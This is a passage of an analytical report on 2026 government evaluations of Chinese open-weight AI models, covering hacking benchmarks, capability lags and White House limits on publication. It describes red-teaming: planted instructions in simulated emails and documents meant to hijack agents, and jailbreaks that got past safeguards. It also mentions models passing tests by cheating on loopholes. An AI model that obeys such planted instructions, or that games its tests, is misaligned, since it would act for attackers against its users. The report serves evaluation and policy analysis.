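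| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and American models | 1.2–1.6 |

Artificial Analysis also found a wider gap between the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which were almost level on CAISI's benchmarks. It gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and V4 Pro 44, against 55 for GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. V4 Pro may therefore have been a poor guide to how far China as a whole was behind.

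Some widely quoted figures measure a difference in scores rather than a lag in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. Equal scores also do not establish equal capability, as when GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied at 96% on PUMaC.

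The evidence for an American lead in mid-2026 is strong, because all these estimates show one. A reasonable range for the lead in general ability is four to eight months, with CAISI's figure at the high end. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, judged V4 Pro consistent with a lead of roughly seven months and thought the lead might be growing.

These lags all measure how long ago American models reached the level of current Chinese ones, but the White House's argument about early warning depends on how long Chinese developers will take to match the newest American model. The two numbers are equal only if both countries advance at the same pace. Scaling01 projected that, if trends continued, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, although the lag measured backward was about five months.

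A lag measured between release dates understates the American lead in development if American companies test their models for longer before release than Chinese companies do. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. For public safety, though, the release date of the Chinese weights matters more, because anyone can download them from then on.

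The warning time can also be shorter for a particular dangerous capability than for general ability. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

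## July to September 2026: the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI has measured hacking more often than any other dangerous ability in PRC models. Between July and September 2026 it published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All three are open-weight models, and each was better at hacking than the one before. The GLM-5.2 report also covered general ability, hijacking and safeguards, while the other two focused on hacking.

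### GLM-5.2's general ability and hacking ability

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. According to CAISI (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Both estimates come from Item Response Theory, the method also used to estimate V4 Pro's eight-month lag.

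Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI disagreed. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Opus 4.6, an older model than either of those Z.ai named, had scored 60% in May. Z.ai published no hacking scores when it released GLM-5.2, so CAISI could not compare its own hacking results with the developer's.

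GLM-5.2 was further behind the best American models than its four-month lag suggests. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting browser flaws, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and 39.3% on the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 70.5% for GPT-5.5. The lag does not reflect how much the leading models had improved since February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared in April with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British testers had ever recorded, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

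### Hijacking, refusals and biology

CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark it built, to test GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The agent works in a simulated office, where CAISI plants malicious instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacker has four goals and can use any of the three kinds of material. CAISI counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

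CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. By contrast, DeepSeek's agents in September 2025 were much easier to hijack than the best American ones. Because tailored attacks had worked far better in its January 2025 experiments, CAISI also ran software that writes attacks for a particular model, tests them and improves them. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but for fewer than the closed American ones.

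That second test was small, with one attacker goal, one place to hide the instructions and five runs. The American models had their developers' filters switched on, which may explain part of their advantage.

To test safeguards against hacking, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, each up to 300 turns long, and counted the turns until the model refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse during any of the ten tasks.

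So the model reacted more to how a request sounded than to the work it involved. An attacker who leaves out the malicious purpose doesn't need a jailbreak. But refusing every exploit task would be a poor remedy, because security researchers also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't check who uses the model.

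GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the details were correct, so the results show how readily the model answers such questions but not how dangerous its answers are.

### What ExploitBench measures

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 milestones. The easiest are reaching the faulty code and crashing V8. Harder ones require the model to read or change memory that should be out of reach, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The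 score is the percentage of available milestones that the model reaches across all 41 flaws.

Partial credit helps the test distinguish between weaker models, which would all score close to zero if only complete exploits counted. But the percentage doesn't show how far a model got on each flaw. A model that reached the first five milestones on every flaw would score about 31%. One that reached all 16 on a third of the flaws and none on the rest would score about 33%, but only this second model could take over a computer.

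ExploitBench gives the model the fix, so the model doesn't have to discover the flaw. The benchmark therefore measures the danger to people who haven't yet installed an update, rather than the danger from undiscovered flaws. Browser makers also put a lot of effort into security, so a low score is weak evidence that a model would fail against easier targets, such as an old server that nobody maintains.

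### Kimi K3 and the simulated company

CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar flaws, the 95% upper confidence limit on Kimi K3's rate of code execution across all such flaws would be about 7%.

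The two institutes also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and the British institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must complete the attack without human help. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens.

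| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's ten attempts varied widely. If one reached step 32 and the average was step 17, the other nine averaged step 15. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often.

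A chance of success may be enough for an attacker. UK AISI estimated that an attempt of this length cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with a similarly priced model would cost less than $500. Hiring an expert for 20 hours would usually cost a company more.

The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-run real one, as CAISI and UK AISI acknowledge. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure there was a way through, which a real network may not have. If a company's defenses had a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each step, an attacker who could otherwise complete all 32 steps would get through undetected only 19% of the time.

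The institutes therefore limited their conclusion to attacks on small, weakly defended companies with vulnerable systems, by someone who directs the model and already has access. There are many such companies, and an attacker can choose among them. The lack of defenders in the tests is therefore a good reason to doubt that Kimi K3 could break into a bank, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could harm a small business.

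Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. This is a weakness in the safeguards, but it makes the capability scores more trustworthy, because refusals did not lower them. The same is true of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment a few days later. Neither document explains the difference.

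Chance could explain the gap between the two scores, but a difference in setup seems more likely. CAISI gave its first score a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second measurement was equally precise, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.6 points about one time in 20. For its own report, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in its usual testing software and adjusted the agent to match the public version closely. The institutes did not say which version they used for the joint assessment. Z.ai later gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4%, close to the joint figure, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

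The discrepancy does not affect Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, since both scores come from the joint assessment. But because of it, readers should ignore differences of two or three points between scores from separate reports. CAISI could have explained the change of setup in one sentence, but it left readers to guess.

### GLM-5.3 and its developer's claims

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. The weights came out on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by an Italian technology site.

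Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. It claimed the best result of any model on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and more than twice GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting them. GLM-5.3 was released only two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model, so the whole improvement came from further training.

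CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic. This agrees with Z.ai on the ranking of open models, but a ranking can't confirm that GLM-5.3 doubled its predecessor's scores. Tests published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30 support that claim. In them, GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

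The table brings together the ExploitBench scores from three sets of tests.

| Model | Score (%) | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | CAISI and UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0 | Z.ai |

If Z.ai's figure is right, GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced that model, and easily passed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is close to the official ones, which counts in favor of its method. But Z.ai had a much stronger motive to get a high score for the new model than for the old one.

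Even if GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had the same total score, they might not be equally capable, because they could have reached different milestones. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 on the later, more serious stages of exploitation, but also that it was weaker at deeper exploitation, according to KrASIA. GLM-5.2 started from a low level, so GLM-5.3 could have improved a lot at these stages and still be weaker there. The number of flaws on which GLM-5.3 achieved code execution would be more useful than its total score, because Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

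GLM-5.3 also did better than other open models, but worse than the leading models, in tests of complete attacks. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

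Z.ai's safeguards did much worse. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open weights are dangerous, so someone else should run the same test. Still, the result is easy to believe, because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development without any jailbreak, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can try to repeat Anthropic's test.

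### The gap in hacking ability

UK AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was a group of simulated networks, including "The Last Ones".

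| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking scale | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |

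CAISI and UK AISI agree closely about GLM-5.2 on short tasks. They used mostly different problems, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for the four-month figure. The gap was wider on the long attack, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also notes that a model may get stuck because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

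The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old American model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so by this measure V4 Pro was more than seven months behind.

UK AISI reported that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025, but this is less certain. The two ranges overlap, and outsiders can't check how comparable they are because the earlier one comes from internal tests. The narrowing is clearest on the short tasks, where the two newer models were four and five months behind.

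An estimate from Epoch AI doesn't fit well with a continued narrowing of the gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February 2026, around the release of Opus 4.6, but CAISI and UK AISI had already judged the older GLM-5.2 to be about equal to Opus 4.6. Together, these estimates would imply that GLM-5.3 was hardly a better hacker than GLM-5.2, although its scores for exploiting flaws had doubled.

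One possible explanation is that GLM-5.3 improved mostly at exploiting software flaws, which may count for less in Epoch's index than in CAISI's. Another is that Epoch would have put GLM-5.2 further behind than the two institutes did. Either way, gaps measured with different sets of tests should not be compared. "Four to seven months" is a reasonable summary as long as the difference between four and seven is not treated as a trend.

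### Whether short tests underestimate unfamiliar models

All of these tests could make Chinese models look weaker than they are. Evaluators have worked with Claude and GPT models for years, often with help from the developers, and know how to get good results from them, but CAISI and UK AISI published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its release. UK AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open models, because it did not search for the prompts and settings that suited them best.

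Two details of CAISI's setup add to the worry. It limited each ExploitBench task by messages (300) instead of weighted tokens, which puts models that work in many small steps at a disadvantage. It also ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each number with half as many bits, because Z.ai seemed to use that form for customers. CAISI checked the compressed model against Z.ai's science and mathematics scores, but those tests involved only short questions, and small errors from compression could do more damage over hundreds of steps.

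The evidence so far suggests that the underestimate is small. Z.ai, which knows its model better than anyone, reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 only three points above CAISI's first result and less than half a point above the joint one. The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai published the score alongside GLM-5.3 and had no reason to show the older model at its best. UK AISI also repeated its short tasks with its full set of 96 and a budget of 50 million tokens, 20 times the earlier budget. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the gap.

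A more serious problem is that people can change open models after the test. Further training of GLM-5.2's base model produced GLM-5.3 and more than doubled the exploitation scores in two months. Few criminals have staff or computers like Z.ai's, but a government might, and nobody needs Z.ai's permission. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 applies only to the weights that Z.ai published in June, and a modified version could be better at hacking.

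Open weights also make the objection unusually easy to test, because they don't change or disappear. CAISI could return to GLM-5.2 a few months later, spend several weeks looking for better prompts and agent software, and publish how much the score rose. A rise of two points would largely answer the objection, while a rise of 15 would mean that readers should add a wide margin to every quick assessment. CAISI could do the same for an American model of similar ability, to see whether the extra effort raises Chinese models' scores more.

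### What a lag means when nobody can recall the weights

UK AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. While the most capable models are closed, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by limiting the release of Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

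Finding a flaw protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers gets little benefit from a four-month head start. Publishing the fix can put the hospital at greater risk for a while, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests models in this situation, so the rise from GLM-5.2's score to GLM-5.3's matters especially to organizations that are slow to update.

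Defenders' time to prepare ends when a model's weights are released, whether or not anyone has tested it. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the release and its GLM-5.3 results 23 days after the weights appeared. Its Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot had planned to publish the weights, too late for defenders to make much use of it. Defenders can learn from these reports what attackers now have, but the reports did not give early warning, which has to come from the tests of American models.

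Z.ai's delay gave its security partners 11 days with GLM-5.3 before everyone else had the weights. That is useful for urgent repairs but adds little to a gap of several months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the protections were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs in place. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by publicly warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

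Open weights also help defenders. A company can run GLM-5.3 on its own machines to look for flaws in its code without sending that code to anyone or waiting for an American developer's approval. UK AISI and Fasano and colleagues both acknowledge such benefits. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders act, because an attacker needs only one flaw that they haven't fixed.

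Even if American developers doubled their lead next year, the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded would still be as good at hacking as they are now. Measuring the lead in months is useful for deciding how quickly to prepare for the next model. A company that wants to know whether it is safe today would learn more from what the best downloadable model can do against a network with working defenses, but neither ExploitBench nor "The Last Ones" measures that.

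## June to November 2026: limits on publication and closer White House control

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. CAISI could still test models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISI later published its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

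Accounts differ on how much the instruction covers. Gizmodo's summary refers to CAISI's model reviews in general, which would include Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a halt to reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models", most of which are American. In November ABC News carried the broadest version, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Nobody has published the instruction itself. In a general statement to the Journal, the White House said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

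### What CAISI published after June

| Date | Publication or event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Joint test of OpenAI's o1, the last report on an individual American model |
| September 30, 2025 | Evaluation of three DeepSeek models |
| December 12, 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
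| July 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23, 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI |
| September 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| Autumn 2026 | Practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

CAISI published three assessments in the two months from July 17, a faster pace than before, so there was no complete and lasting halt. Two of them came out in July, before the August 1 deadline for agencies to set up the new testing system, which is also inconsistent with a blanket pause until the executive order was in effect.

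A short blanket pause in June remains possible, but the publication dates are poor evidence for one. CAISI published no model assessment for 77 days before the GLM-5.2 report, but it had also gone 73 days between its first two evaluations of Chinese models and 140 days before the V4 Pro evaluation. Nobody had reported a halt during either of those earlier gaps.

A halt limited to American models would fit all the dates. But CAISI had already gone 18 months without publishing a report on an individual American model, so the lack of such reports after June was not a change. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, perhaps under its new agreements with developers, but outsiders cannot tell.

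Even if the halt covered American models, CAISI still published some scores for them. Its July report on GLM-5.2 gave results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks, including 57.2% on ExploitBench. Mythos was one of the models that had made officials worry about publication. Six days later, in the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI and UK AISI gave averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. They may have done this out of caution or just to keep the document short.

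CAISI is probably not allowed to publish separate reports on the leading American models but can use their scores for comparison. The limit could instead depend on whether a model's weights are open, because every model that CAISI publicly assessed after June was both Chinese and intended for open release. A report on a new American open-weight model would help to settle this, but CAISI has not published one.

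The claim that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which ABC News carried on November 8, is too broad. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 only 52 days earlier.

CAISI stopped publishing censorship scores for Chinese models. Both of its 2025 evaluations included them, but none of the three assessments after June 2026 did. On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the White House had specifically told CAISI to study censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording allows CAISI to stop publishing them, but it is still odd that CAISI dropped the one subject on which the White House had asked for public reports on Chinese models while it went on publishing their hacking scores.

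### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a second system for testing advanced models. The order never mentions CAISI or its reports, so the halt was a separate decision by officials.

Trump told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a threshold set by the agencies becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

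The text makes no exception for foreign or open-weight models. In August, however, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the resulting framework applied to proprietary models and excluded open ones. A practical reason for this is that the government can borrow a model before its release only if the developer cooperates, and Chinese developers are unlikely to. But the framework therefore leaves out GLM-5.3, which, by its developer's figures, came within three points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

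The Treasury, the Pentagon through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, run the process. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department, represented by the director of NIST, is among those they must consult. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice". People who spoke to the Journal said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

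Developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered, lend the government a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. If a company plans to release a model to banks and power companies on September 30 and to everyone else a month later, the government's 30 days start on August 31 at the earliest.

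Thirty days is enough for a basic assessment. CAISI had no early access to GLM-5.2 and finished its report 22 days after the model's release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to find some risks, and a developer would also need time to fix whatever the testers found. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

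Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under this part of the order. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expected that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary terms. The government soon imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Companies that have seen the government take a competitor's product offline will be more reluctant to decline an invitation to share their own.

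Only the benchmarking process is secret. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but Trump did not require them to publish anything. The next sentence of the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase most naturally means the decision that a model is covered, and the Federation of American Scientists reads it that way. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took it to include the decision to share results, which would let the NSA director decide which researchers may see them.

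The federation's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. Suppose the secret test has 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 20. If three tasks have loopholes, a model that solved 17 properly and cheated on three would be covered by mistake. CAISI found such loopholes in its own CVE-Bench and published its findings so that other evaluators could avoid them. The NSA may be just as careful, but outsiders would be unable to check.

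The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, work with the agencies involved, and don't depend on AI developers for money. They would provide a second opinion without making the tests public. The federation also wants NIST to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to the best models is valuable and there is no public rule for who gets it.

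The administration has also withheld documents about the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy is easy to justify for the hacking tasks, but much harder for the general terms on which private companies lend their models to the government, because those terms would not help anyone break into a computer.

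### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Detailed test results can save attackers a lot of trial and error by showing which stages of an attack a model handles well or which jailbreak got past its filters.

Secrecy can also make the tests better. The NSA presumably knows how foreign governments break into networks and which weaknesses remain unfixed. Its staff can turn that knowledge into realistic tasks only if the tasks stay secret, which also keeps them out of models' training data. Developers may also share more under the confidentiality terms that Trump's order promises them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a collection of sensitive details about models and weaknesses is a target for hackers.

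These are good reasons to hide tasks and attack methods, but much weaker reasons to hide total scores. They also don't explain which reports CAISI kept publishing. If officials only wanted to avoid helping attackers, they would have stopped the reports on Chinese models first. An attacker who reads that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model for hacking can download it the same day, whereas using a closed American model to write exploits still requires getting past its developer's filters.

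CAISI has a good reason to publish those reports. Z.ai had already advertised GLM-5.3's hacking ability, so attackers knew about it, and defenders needed an independent measurement. The same reasoning applies to American models once they are on sale, because their developers advertise them too. Withholding results on American models also conceals less than it seems to, because UK AISI tests the same closed models and still publishes comparisons that name them.

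On June 26, Budd argued for openness in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), which praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). His examples were all about the faults of Chinese models, so CAISI could satisfy much of his letter by publishing only on those models.

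Publishing only the flaws in Chinese models would also mislead readers. Suppose CAISI finds three serious flaws in each of five American and five Chinese models, reports the American flaws privately to the developers, and publishes the Chinese ones. The public record would show 15 flaws in Chinese models and none in American ones. Buyers would wrongly conclude that the Chinese models were worse, even if every published statement were true.

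The record is less lopsided than that. The GLM-5.2 report includes tests of American models' safeguards, and in May CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model. But CAISI chose those comparisons, and its private findings on American models could be better or worse. The companies' own documents don't resolve this. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Either CAISI found nothing important or the companies left its findings out.

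CAISI could avoid most of this problem by publishing total scores for American models as soon after release as it does for Chinese ones, while keeping the tasks and successful attacks private. It came close in July, when it published Mythos Preview's scores next to GLM-5.2's.

### Directors and money

CAISI lacked stable leadership during these changes. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility toward Burns's former employer, Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

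The Commerce Department then announced that Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, would be "the next Director", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned on July 20, three days after the GLM-5.2 report came out. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement to The Daily Signal gave no sign of that. Khanna's letter treats both departures as White House removals. Officials gave no reason for Fall's resignation, according to Quartz (2026), so the evidence of a removal is much stronger for Burns.

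Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but almost 16 weeks later it had not done so. Because Raman also runs NIST, CAISI has no full-time leader to argue for its reports when other officials want to hold them back.

CAISI usually receives $10 million a year from Congress. A $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology, spread over two years, temporarily raised its funding. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million. By this count, UK AISI had almost six times as much money, and it had more than three times as many staff.

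Some lawmakers wanted the House bill on CAISI to provide more than $20 million a year, but a procedural rule kept it within a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because a department that exists to promote business may not always want its testers to find problems.

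### The second renaming

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's name for AI in a September executive order, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he said at the end of that month he would make the change official.

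The administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots, whereas researchers normally use it for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The "SI" in the title of CAISI's November draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, therefore refers to AI in general, not to a superhuman model. The draft is about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

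In 2025 Lutnick had changed the office's name and mandate together. This time its tasks stayed the same, and the more important change was who the staff reported to.

### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff and did not publicly identify the office. An informal arrangement leaves few written records for Congress to examine.

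Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. The concern is reasonable, because White House officials had reportedly already stopped some reports and removed a director. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a measurement, but officials can still influence what the public learns by deciding which reports come out and when.

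Supporters argue that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in the year support the idea that it could also increase CAISI's influence. CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president. Technical staff have a better chance of being heard if they report to one of those people.

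The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget and sometimes find a loan, but only Congress can provide a lasting increase. CAISI might even lose support there if members came to see it as a political office.

A testing office can have close ties to government leaders and still publish, as UK AISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from a British intelligence agency. In July, the institute published an analysis comparing named American models with Chinese ones. CAISI has no similar record of publishing on American models to protect it, and no law sets out its tasks. Congress could make such ties safer for CAISI by adding a publication schedule to the bill that would establish it in law, so that officials who wanted to withhold a report would have to explain why.

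## Biological and chemical risk, and hidden backdoors: assigned work with little published

In June 2025 Lutnick listed biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside hacking, and told CAISI to look for backdoors in foreign models. CAISI has since published much less on these subjects than on hacking. It has reported how readily DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 answered dangerous biology questions, but not whether the answers would have helped anyone. None of the reported findings from its six evaluations of PRC models deals specifically with chemical weapons or backdoors.

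### Why refusals don't measure danger

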